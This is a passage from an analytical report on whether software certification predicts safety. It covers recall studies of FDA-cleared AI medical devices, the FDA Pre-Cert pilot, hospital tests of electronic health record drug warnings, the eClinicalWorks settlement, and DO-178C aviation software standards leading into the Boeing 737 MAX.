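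Little public information is available about how these devices were tested. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the FDA's decision summaries for 691 devices authorised by July 2023. Nearly half of the summaries (46.7 percent) gave no study design. Of the 368 that did, six described a randomised trial. Most studies whose timing was clear used only existing data, and the median sample size was 300. Three summaries reported patient outcomes. Summaries from 2021 onwards were more likely than earlier ones to report efficacy, but less likely to give safety assessment results (13 percent, compared with 37 percent).

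Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered clinical trials of every AI medical device authorised by early December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would feel directly, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy.

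Both counts probably understate the evidence. Public summaries may omit material that manufacturers sent to the FDA, and Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly by following links in those summaries, so they would have missed a trial that a summary did not link. Nobody would expect a mortality trial for a function that sharpens an image, either. But hospitals see only the public record, and for most of these devices it does not show whether patients did better.

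### Recalls and missing clinical studies

If testing before clearance matters, devices with weaker evidence should have more recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI-enabled devices and found recalls for 60 (6.3 percent). Those 60 devices had 182 recall events, of which 79 (43.4 percent) came within a year of clearance, about double the percentage for all 510(k) devices.

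Lee and colleagues then classified each device by whether its FDA summary reported no clinical validation, a test on existing data or a prospective trial. After adjusting for medical specialty, type of manufacturer and whether clearance came before 2020, they found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). They suggested that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures of AI, and that investor pressure for faster launches may explain the result for public companies.

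The 43.4 percent figure exaggerates how early the recalls came. Many of the 950 devices were so new that any recall had to come early. The figure also counts recalls instead of devices, and in Lin and colleagues' data one device accounted for 27 of 113 recalls. Lee and colleagues also estimated the time to each device's first recall, which avoids both problems. By that estimate, 3.4 percent of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5 percent within three years and 8.2 percent within five. The risk was still highest in the first year, and by the fourth and fifth it had fallen below 1 percent a year.

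In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on 903 devices and found recalls for 43 (4.8 percent).

| Ren and colleagues | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
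| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The two teams started from almost the same FDA list, but Lee and colleagues found 17 more devices with recalls. Their search ran up to three months later, which would add only about eight devices even at the first-year rate of 3.4 percent. They also included 47 more devices. The remaining difference probably comes from how each team matched recalls to devices, since one recall can cover several clearances of the same product. With so few recalls, such choices can noticeably change a result.

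Before adjustment, devices without a clinical study in Ren and colleagues' data had three times the recall rate of devices with one, close to the earlier odds ratio of 2.8. Adjusting for more than 30 characteristics removed most of the difference. Devices with missing study information had a hazard ratio of 1.39, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, meaning the true value has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The interval includes 1, but Ren and colleagues still counted missing study information as raising risk because their rule required only an 80 percent probability that the ratio was above 1. Being known to have had no study did not appear among the factors that met the rule.

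The model also estimates the risk for a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware and has no reported problems. Its chance of a recall within a year is 3.7 percent with a clinical study, 4.9 percent without one and 5.4 percent if that information is missing. Each interval runs from under 2 percent to over 12 percent.

### How far the second study weakens the first

The main reason to doubt the earlier result is that Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware. Ren and colleagues found that devices combining software with hardware had 4.45 times the hazard of recall of software alone (1.92 to 10.66). A scanner has motors, cooling systems and moving tables that can break, and its maker may obtain clearance for a new AI function with laboratory tests alone. If scanners more often lack clinical studies, the lack of a study will appear to increase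 the risk of recall even if it has no effect.

This could account for the whole gap. Suppose that only 25 of the 505 devices with a study contained hardware, compared with 214 of the other 398, and that having a study did not affect the recall rate of either kind of device. The recall rates in the table would then produce about 13 recalls among devices with a study and 30 among the rest, the numbers Ren and colleagues observed. The real split was probably less uneven, but a milder one would still create much of the difference.

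The same reasoning applies to publicly traded companies. Seven large, publicly traded manufacturers hold 288 of the 399 authorisations for imaging equipment in Alshahrani's count. They sell complicated machines in large numbers and have departments that handle recalls. The odds ratio of 5.9 may therefore reflect what these companies make and how diligently they report faults, rather than hurried launches.

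On the other hand, Ren and colleagues' adjustment may have removed too much. They assumed that most characteristics have little effect, so their model pulls weak estimates towards a hazard ratio of 1. This is sensible with 43 recalls and more than 30 variables, but it can shrink a real effect. The model also adjusts for problems reported after the device went on sale. If poor testing causes malfunctions that lead to recalls, this adjustment hides part of the harm done by poor testing. Some of the reports may even describe the fault that led to the recall.

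The credible interval also extends above 2.8, so the second study doesn't rule out an effect as large as the first one reported. But it shows that the evidence for such an effect is weak. A hospital that knows nothing else about a device can still treat a missing study as a useful warning, though it would learn more from knowing whether the device contains hardware. Regulators considering compulsory studies have weaker evidence, because nobody has shown how many recalls those studies would prevent.

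A later paper, *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026), presents a model trained on device characteristics that appears to predict recalls far better. In a test on 261 devices, it identified 10 of the 12 with recalls and raised three false alarms. However, the recall records came from Lee and colleagues, so the result is not independent confirmation. Grasel and colleagues also used a language model to fill in missing values, mostly for devices with recalls, so their classifier may partly have learned to recognise the filled-in records.

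### What went wrong in the recalled devices

Software causes a much larger share of recalls among AI-enabled devices than among devices in general. Chen and colleagues found that software design was the recorded cause of 68 of the 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices with 510(k) clearance (42 percent). The figure was 7 percent for other 510(k) devices and 32 percent for recalls that mentioned software somewhere in the record. Counting other software causes, such as badly controlled changes, raises the share for AI-enabled devices to 46 percent, or to 60 percent if the 37 recalls still under investigation are excluded.

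Lin and colleagues put the share at 75 percent. They read the stated reasons for 113 recalls and sorted them by type of problem, whereas Chen and colleagues used the cause recorded in the FDA's database. Lin's examples include scans that appeared as mirror images, software that could bring up a different patient's scan for comparison, and wrong radiation doses. Other recalls were for a cracked probe handle, lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, and short battery life.

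Few of these examples involve a trained model reaching a wrong conclusion. Muehlematter and colleagues judged in 2023 that only a few recalls might have affected the AI components. Current recall rates therefore reflect the ordinary software and hardware around the AI more than the AI itself. This limits what the studies of clinical evidence can show, because a trial of diagnostic accuracy would not reveal that a table lock can jam.

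How people use a device also affects its safety. Ren and colleagues sorted problem reports from the United States and safety notices from 18 European countries into standard categories. Of the 43 devices with recalls, 12 had use problems, meaning that people did not use the device as its maker expected. Software operation faults affected 11, and wrong or unexpected output affected 10. A review of a device under its intended conditions of use is poorly suited to finding use problems.

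### Why few recalls need not mean safe devices

Lin and colleagues found that 5.8 percent of AI-enabled devices had been recalled. They noted that this was lower than the rate for other 510(k) devices, which was about 11 percent in the studies above. A buyer might conclude that AI-enabled devices are safer.

Much of the gap in recall rates comes from shorter follow-up of AI-enabled devices. In Alshahrani's count, 60.5 percent of their authorisations date from 2023 or later, while the median device in the largest study of 510(k) recalls had been on sale for more than nine years. Dubin and colleagues estimate that 12.6 percent of cleared devices are recalled within nine years, which at a steady rate would mean about 7 percent within five. Lee and colleagues' five-year estimate for AI-enabled devices is 8.2 percent. The steady rate is a simplification, and the 7 percent would be higher if recalls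 cluster early, but little of the apparent advantage of AI-enabled devices remains. Three-quarters of them are also software alone, with no parts to wear out, so they should have fewer recalls than infusion pumps or hip implants.

Manufacturers can also correct a software fault in a routine update, and unless they report the correction as a recall, the database will not show it. Lee and colleagues list such updates among the limits of their study. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9 percent of radiology AI devices had received software version updates, though most updates probably add features or fix trivial faults. A quick repair is good for patients, but if it is not reported as a recall, two devices with the same defect can have different recall records.

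Wrong answers from software are harder to notice than equipment breakdowns. A nurse will see that an infusion pump has stopped, but if a program fails to mark a small tumour and the radiologist also misses it, nobody may know for years, and even then nobody may connect the delayed diagnosis with the software. Clinicians do not reliably catch such errors, and a clinician who accepts a wrong answer has no reason to report it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing an explanation with the advice did not significantly help.

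Accuracy can also decline gradually as patients, equipment or clinical practice change. The US Veterans Health Administration used a prediction model nationwide, and the proportion of its alarms that were correct fell over time. During such a decline, no single alarm looks like a malfunction.

Lin and colleagues found only 489 reports, covering 36 of the 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. They doubted that a system that relies on people to report problems captures diagnostic errors at all, and suggested using hospitals' electronic records.

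### The Pre-Cert pilot

Software that changes every few weeks fits poorly into a system that reviews one product at a time. In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to explore certifying companies as well. It would examine how a company designs, tests and maintains software, and certify the company if it met the standard. A precertified company could then submit less information about each new product, and for some products perhaps none. The pilot focused on software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that analyses heart rhythms, whether or not it used AI.

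In September 2017 the FDA chose nine of the more than 100 companies that had expressed interest in its software precertification pilot: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The limit of nine came from the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which a federal agency needs special approval to collect the same information from ten or more parties. The FDA wanted a mixture of large and small companies and of high- and low-risk products, but it also considered each company's record of quality. It could therefore learn from the nine what good developers do, but not whether an appraisal distinguishes good developers from bad ones.

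The plan had four parts. In an "excellence appraisal", FDA staff would judge the company against five principles, including product quality and responsibility for cybersecurity. They would then decide how risky a particular product was and what review it needed. A "streamlined review" would cover what the appraisal had not. After launch, the company would share data on how the product performed.

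The appraisals took three to four days. The FDA's 2019 mid-year update describes teams with at least a software expert, a clinical expert, a premarket reviewer, a compliance expert and a specialist in business operations. Companies showed the teams the tools, data and measurements their staff used for selected products. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA did much of this work through documents and remote meetings, and concluded that this was a workable substitute for a long visit.

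### The mock reviews

The FDA first used submissions it had already reviewed to test whether an appraisal could replace part of a product review. Its staff wrote a mock appraisal summary from their visits to the pilot companies and public comments, then gave it to experienced reviewers with selected parts of each original submission. The reviewers had to say whether they could reach a decision, and the FDA reported in 2019 that they generally could.

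This is a lenient test because the reviewers judged whether they had enough information to decide, not whether the decision would be right. The appraisal summary was also a composite, so it did not describe each product's actual developer.

In the next, more demanding round, FDA staff reviewed traditional submissions and shortened packages in stages, masking parts of the software documentation, and compared the outcomes. Every product still went through the normal process, so the trial did not affect patients. The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports that reviewers varied in which of the masked details they needed to reach a comparable result. Documents showing that a product's clinical evidence and performance matched its intended use remained essential. Companies had plenty of data on user experience and on how quickly they addressed safety risks, but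 the FDA found it harder to identify measures of whether patients benefited.

The FDA planned to run its next tests on products it had already authorised. Such tests can show whether a shorter review lets acceptable software through, but they provide little information on whether it would also let through software that the full review rejects, which is the error that matters most for safety.

### What the final report found

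FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reported on the pilot, which closed in September 2022, and found the appraisals valuable. FDA staff learned more from measurements of how a company's processes performed over time than from its written procedures. They collected 250 indicators and metrics in nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks, in which a company withdraws a new version and restores the old one. The FDA thought it could review development information that applies to all of a company's products once instead of with every submission.

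The first appraisals had no preset criteria, and their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. Reviewers wanted either a simple statement that the company had passed or a full report they could examine, because short summaries raised more questions than they answered. The FDA also concluded that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that such reviews were especially valuable for high-risk and new devices. It was not yet ready to say which low-risk devices would need only an appraisal.

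The pilot ended mainly because of limits on the FDA's legal authority. Under its existing powers, the FDA could formally try the approach only on De Novo submissions, and the nine participating companies produced few of those. Each De Novo decision also sets rules, called special controls, for every later device whose manufacturer claims equivalence, so rules written for a pilot company's product would have bound other manufacturers that had never undergone an appraisal. The FDA also could not require participants to hand over data beyond what the law already demanded. It concluded that the model was "not practical to implement" under its current authority and that a new approach would need legislation.

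In *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022), Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer for device companies, said that the FDA should have known from the beginning that it lacked the necessary authority. The approach would also favour established companies over start-ups, because it partly rewards a track record that even careful newcomers do not yet have.

Even with the necessary powers, the FDA would have needed different data to learn whether precertification predicts safer software. It would have had to appraise many companies, good and bad, and then compare failures among their products, but the pilot produced no failure rates for the nine companies' products. The pilot rested on the assumption that consistent and rigorous development processes lead to safe and effective products, a premise for which the National Research Council committee had found little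 evidence in 2007. Certificates for AI developers' management systems depend on the same premise.

Thompson preferred a narrower idea that the FDA had proposed in 2019, in which a manufacturer and the agency agree in advance how an algorithm may change and how the manufacturer will test each change. The FDA adopted a version of it in final guidance in 2024. According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, manufacturers can now update their AI models without a new submission if they specified the updates in advance. The clearance then covers versions that did not exist when the FDA reviewed the product, if the manufacturer follows the plan.

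## Certified electronic health records tested in working hospitals

The FDA's precertification pilot ended without figures on how the participating companies' software performed in use. Such figures exist for electronic health records, the systems in which hospitals and doctors keep notes, test results and prescriptions. A federal programme certifies this software, and hospitals separately test their installed systems by entering dangerous drug orders for invented patients and checking whether a warning appears.

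### The certificate and the money attached to it

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the certification programme. ONC writes the criteria, currently 60, and HHS approves independent organisations to test and certify products. A developer declares that its software meets the criteria and then has to pass the tests. The testers follow published procedures, so developers know beforehand what they will have to demonstrate.

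Most certification criteria describe a function, such as checking for drug-drug and drug-allergy interactions when a clinician enters an order (ONC, *Criteria Updates Quick Reference*, 2024). Other criteria cover encryption, the log of who did what in a patient's record, and data exchange with other systems.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes the programme as voluntary, but customers had a strong reason to insist on a certificate. Under the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, the government paid hospitals and doctors who adopted certified software and used it in specified ways. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), a law firm's commentary, describes the law's incentives as financial "carrots and sticks". Buyers who chose uncertified software could not get the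 federal payments, so the certificate mattered to them even if they never asked how reliably the software worked.

### Dangerous orders for invented patients

Researchers at the University of Utah and Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston designed the hospital test. The Leapfrog Group includes it in its voluntary annual survey of hospital safety. A hospital downloads a set of invented patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and admits them to its own live system. A clinician then orders drugs for them and records whether the system warns about each order or blocks it. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real incidents in which patients were injured or died.

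The test also includes harmless orders, so a hospital cannot score well by setting its system to warn about everything. Staff have up to six hours to complete the test, and most finish in two or three. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that take too long or report too many warnings on harmless orders, which happens to fewer than 1 percent of hospitals a year.

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed 8,657 yearly results from 2,314 hospitals between 2009 and 2018. The table shows the average percentage of dangerous orders that produced a warning or a block.

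| Type of order | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and single doses | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as daily doses and laboratory results | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's illness | 20.4% | 33.2% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 17.7% (2011) | 33.2% |

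Even in 2018, about a third of the dangerous orders went through without a warning. The basic checks worked 85.6 percent of the time that year, but the advanced ones lowered the overall score to 65.6 percent. Classen and colleagues therefore misdescribe their own result when they conclude that the systems meet "the most basic safety standards" less than 70 percent of the time.

The scores improved as certified software spread, but this is weak evidence that certification improved them. Only 157 hospitals took the test in 2009, compared with 1,812 in 2018, so the two averages describe different groups. Hospitals that repeated the test could also learn what it covered. Allergy warnings, one of the functions that ONC's criteria require, already worked 93 percent of the time in 2009, before those criteria existed. The study also does not separate certified systems from uncertified ones, so it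 can show that functions were missing in practice, but not whether uncertified systems would have done worse.

The hospitals volunteered and were probably more interested in safety than others, so scores nationwide may be lower. Hospitals also ran the test themselves, and when one took it twice in a year, the analysis used the better score.

Classen and colleagues did not measure injuries, so their study does not show whether the warnings prevented harm. They cite a 2013 study in which each 5 percent increase in the score went with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. At that rate, the national rise of nearly 12 points would mean about nine fewer injuries per 100 admissions, which seems too many to credit to warnings alone. Hospitals with high scores probably also handle drugs more carefully in other ways.

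### Different scores from the same vendor

If the software determined the result, hospitals using the same vendor should have had similar scores. Vendors' average scores over the whole period ranged from 53.4 to 67.4 percent. The most common vendor, which the researchers call vendor A, had the highest average, but the second most common had one of the lowest. After adjusting for hospital size, location, ownership and similar characteristics, Classen and colleagues found that vendor A's hospitals scored about 11 points higher than a combined group of hospitals using smaller vendors (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 14).

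However, the vendor accounted for only 9.9 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the hospital characteristics raised this to 14.6 percent. In 2018 the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 15.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of hospitals scored between 50 and 81 percent. Removing the differences between vendors would reduce the standard deviation only to roughly 14.6 points.

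Some of the remaining variation comes from local set-up. Hospitals often buy their drug-safety tools separately from the record system, and they largely decide how to install and maintain both. They also have a reason to switch some warnings off, because clinicians who see too many start to ignore them all. Each of the nine leading vendors had at least one hospital with a perfect score, so some version of each vendor's system could produce all the warnings when set up well.

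Local set-up does not account for all of the unexplained 85 percent, though. The researchers recorded the vendor, not the exact product or version, and one vendor may have several in use at once. Chance and unmeasured differences between hospitals also play a part. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a buyer who knew only the vendor's name could predict little about how well a particular hospital's warnings worked.

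The paper has some errors in its vendor results. For example, it gives the upper limit of vendor G's confidence interval as both 7.81 and 10.20, and only 10.20 fits the estimate. These errors don't affect the main findings.

*Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst et al., 2023) compared test scores at 112 hospitals with users' survey ratings of their systems and found that the two were associated. Its data came from 2017 and 2018, so this later study does not update the trend. Good design may make a system both safer and easier to use, or a hospital that sets up its system carefully may improve both.

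### eClinicalWorks and the 16 drug codes

In the hospital test, software that could probably give a warning often did not. By contrast, the US government alleged that health record software from eClinicalWorks, a large vendor based in Massachusetts, had never met the criteria and that the company had hidden this from its certifier.

One criterion required certified software to be able to retrieve any standardised drug code from a complete database. These codes identify drugs in a form that other computer systems can read. According to the Justice Department's 2017 statement *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the certification test needed only 16 codes, and eClinicalWorks typed those 16 directly into its software. The software would therefore have given correct answers in the test without having the required retrieval function. One health IT expert quoted in RACmonitor's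 *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement* compared this with the Volkswagen cars whose software recognised an emissions test.

The government also alleged that the software did not accurately log users' actions and that, in certain situations, it did not reliably record diagnostic imaging orders or check for drug interactions. It further alleged that the software did not meet the requirements for moving patient data to another vendor's system, which would have made it harder for a dissatisfied practice to switch.

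In the government's view, these defects disqualified the software on which doctors based their claims for federal payments, so eClinicalWorks had caused them to submit false claims. A doctor could also have taken a missing interaction warning to mean that a prescription was safe. Classen says in Healio's *Safety performance of EHRs vary widely* (2020) that physicians have come to rely on these systems to make sure patients get safe care. The Justice Department did not describe any particular patient injury.

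The company and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million, nearly all of it owed jointly by the company and three of its founders. The settlement also covered allegations that the company had paid kickbacks to customers who promoted its product. The Justice Department called the claims "allegations only", noted that nobody had determined liability, and did not report any admission by the company. The payment and its conditions are undisputed, but the account of the 16 codes comes from the government.

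For five years the company had to employ an outside organisation to assess its software quality controls and report twice a year. It also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, give them free software updates and let them transfer their data to another vendor without penalty.

### Test content and local set-up

eClinicalWorks could allegedly pass because it knew which drugs the test would use. A better test could prevent this. Suppose a database holds 10,000 drug codes and a developer has typed in 16. If the assessor picks one code at random, the chance that it is among the 16 is 0.16 percent, so a single unpredictable question would almost certainly expose the shortcut. The hospital test takes a step in this direction, because staff receive the patients and orders only when they begin and have a few hours to finish.

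Unpredictable questions would not help when a warning works in the laboratory but then stops working because a hospital changed a setting or connected a different drug database. The certificate would accurately describe the product its assessor saw, but the hospital would be using an altered one. Only a test of the installed system can find this, and the hospital has to repeat it whenever the system changes. Raj Ratwani, who directs a research centre on human factors in healthcare, urged hospitals in an editorial reported by Healio to run such tests regularly, particularly after upgrades and downtime. He also proposed making the tests part of hospital accreditation. That would make the organisation that controls the settings responsible for testing them, whereas ONC's certificate binds only the developer.

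ONC's interaction criterion covers drug-drug and drug-allergy checks, but not warnings that a drug is unsuitable for a patient's illness. In 2018, those warnings appeared for only a third of the dangerous orders. A product could fully meet the criterion, in the laboratory and in the hospital, and still miss those orders.

### Real-world testing and the 2026 rule

The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016 before the eClinicalWorks settlement, required developers to test their certified software in the kind of setting where they sell it. ONC's rules then required them to submit a testing plan every year and report the results.

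This duty was narrower than its name, "real-world testing", suggests. It concerned interoperability, the ability of systems to exchange and use each other's data. A developer could show that its software sent records correctly to another hospital without checking whether drug warnings worked. Classen and colleagues' published scores end in 2018, before developers had to submit plans, so they cannot show whether the duty affected safety.

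The government has since begun withdrawing much of it. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS eases regulations on EHR vendors* reports that HHS announced on 30 June 2025 that it would no longer penalise developers for failing to submit plans. In December 2025, HHS proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that these included all 13 privacy and security criteria, among them the audit log that eClinicalWorks had allegedly failed to keep accurately. They also included the criteria for quality management and "safety-enhanced design", which is meant to reduce mistakes caused by poor screen design. HHS did not propose removing the drug interaction criterion.

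*ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule, which HHS released in October 2026, removes 14 criteria and revises seven. Most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026. HHS kept the privacy and security criteria after healthcare providers objected. Providers feared that they would have to check for themselves whether the features existed and that developers might drop them to save money, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to demand such features in a contract. Even if certification is weak evidence of how a system performs after installation, it can spare each buyer from checking that a feature exists.

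The rule also removes the requirement to show clinicians how a predictive tool was trained and validated. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, compares this information to a nutrition label. Gayed reports that ONC concluded busy clinicians made little use of it.

The requirement for annual real-world testing plans has ended permanently. According to Gayed, developers will have to report results only for the interfaces through which other programs request data. Safety-enhanced design remains a criterion, but developers will attest that they meet it instead of submitting laboratory tests with users, with penalties for false statements. In the eClinicalWorks case, the company paid only after a software technician who had worked for New York City filed a whistleblower lawsuit, for which he received about $30 million.

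## Aircraft software under DO-178C and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines have much less freedom to change flight software than hospitals have to change the settings of a certified health record system after installing it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete aircraft or engines, because many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between systems that seemed separate. Airliners also have an excellent safety record, so aviation is a good place to look for a certificate that predicts safe software. Yet two newly certified Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down.

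### Failure categories and assurance levels

Engineers first list what each system on the aircraft does and what would happen if it stopped working, worked wrongly or acted when it should not. They put each of these failure conditions into one of five categories. A catastrophic condition prevents continued safe flight and landing. A hazardous one greatly reduces safety margins or overloads the crew so much that they may not do their jobs properly. The category sets both a tolerable failure rate and the amount of checking the software needs (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*).

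| Failure condition | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Minor | no figure | D | 28 |
| No effect | no figure | E | none |

The counts are from DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the software standard. DO-178C, which replaced it in 2012, kept the same structure and added supplements on methods such as mathematical proof. An objective states what developers must achieve, such as being able to trace every requirement to the code and to a test, and developers choose the method. People independent of the development team must do some of the work.

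The objective that Level A adds to Level B is a form of test coverage called MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Rushby points out that MC/DC has two benefits besides thorough testing. Developers write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so the requirements have to be about as detailed as the code. The tests also expose code that no requirement calls for. The standard does not explain these purposes, so a developer who substitutes another method could lose the two additional benefits without anyone noticing.

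The FAA-approved engineers who examine this evidence usually work for the manufacturer, because the agency doesn't have enough staff. Critics say this is a conflict of interest. Defenders reply that these engineers know the system better than an outsider could, and that there are more of them.

### One failure in a billion hours

US and European rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance interprets as not expected during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby converts this into a failure rate by assuming a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours altogether. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, each of those 100 conditions must occur less than about once in a billion hours for none to be expected in the life of the fleet.

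A second calculation gives the same figure. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among 100 failure conditions gives one per billion hours for each.

Modern fleets are much larger. If 5,000 aircraft each flew the same hours, they would total about 500 million hours, and 100 conditions that each just met the target would produce about 50 catastrophic failures. The guidance calls the target an aid to engineering judgement, and manufacturers clearly have to do better than it requires.

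Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. If failures occur at a steady rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below r, this chance must be at most 5 percent, so T must be at least about 3/r. For one failure in a billion hours, that means 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand test rigs running day and night. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and strictly, the count should restart from zero after the fault is fixed, because the software has changed.

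Years of service don't solve the problem either. If an aircraft type had flown 30 million hours without a software failure, that would show, with the same confidence, only that the failure rate was below one per 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the target rate.

DO-178C requires evidence that the software is correct, but the safety targets are failure rates. Rushby calls the connection between the two a conundrum. The tolerable failure rate is a hundred times lower at Level A than at Level B, but Level A adds only one objective and requires more independence.

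Rushby argues, as in his 2014 paper with Littlewood and Strigini, that stricter checking makes fault-free software more likely. The chance of failure is then at most the probability that the software is imperfect multiplied by the probability that it fails if it is imperfect. Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and require enough testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so the upper limit on the chance of failure is the probability that the software is imperfect.

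Taken at face value, the absence of crashes would mean that a Level A program has about a one in a billion chance of being imperfect. Rushby doubts this, because software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several incidents, on systems that had flown far fewer than a billion hours. He puts the failure rate of recent software at perhaps one in 10 million hours, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, and that testing alone could leave an imperfect program with only a one in 1,000 chance of failing. To account for that failure rate, the standard would then need to reduce the chance of imperfection only to one in 10,000. The estimate is rough, since it treats hourly rates and probabilities as interchangeable, but it shows how software could have a very good record even if the standard provided much weaker assurance.

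### The record and what might explain it

Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. Computerised warning systems had also largely eliminated crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, previously the cause of about half of all aviation deaths. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine aviation authorities outside the United States, reports that airlines worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. It also reports that one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years. These figures cover accidents from all causes, so they are weak evidence about software in particular.

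Rushby thought DO-178B seemed to work, and gave several reasons that lie partly or wholly outside the standard's text. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and regulators use the findings in later rules. Airliners resemble each other and change substantially only every 10 or 20 years, so one standard can suit them all and keep up with the changes. A small number of experienced companies write most of the software, and aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus used to supervise them closely.

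Any of these could explain the record even if the standard contributed little, an objection Graydon and Holloway raised in 2014. Rushby noticed that companies were moving software work to suppliers without a tradition of safety culture, while aircraft makers were watching their suppliers less closely. This change might help distinguish the explanations, because if culture and supervision had kept flying safe, failures should increase even though the standard stayed the same. Nobody outside the companies could check, because the companies do not publish their internal data.

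Unmanned military aircraft do not have to meet the standards for passenger aircraft, and Rushby notes that their safety record is poor. This is weak evidence that certification improves safety, because these aircraft also have no pilot on board and fly different missions.

The incident reports give a better idea of where the standard helps. Rushby found that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. We would expect this if DO-178B were good at making code match its requirements but less good at ensuring the requirements were right. Like the study of fatal accidents that the National Research Council cited, these reports leave out the errors that checking caught.

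### The function that pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, changed how it handled when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a large surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

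Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make, and let it move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

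Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Birds and ground equipment sometimes damage these sensors. An earlier MCAS on a US Air Force tanker used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

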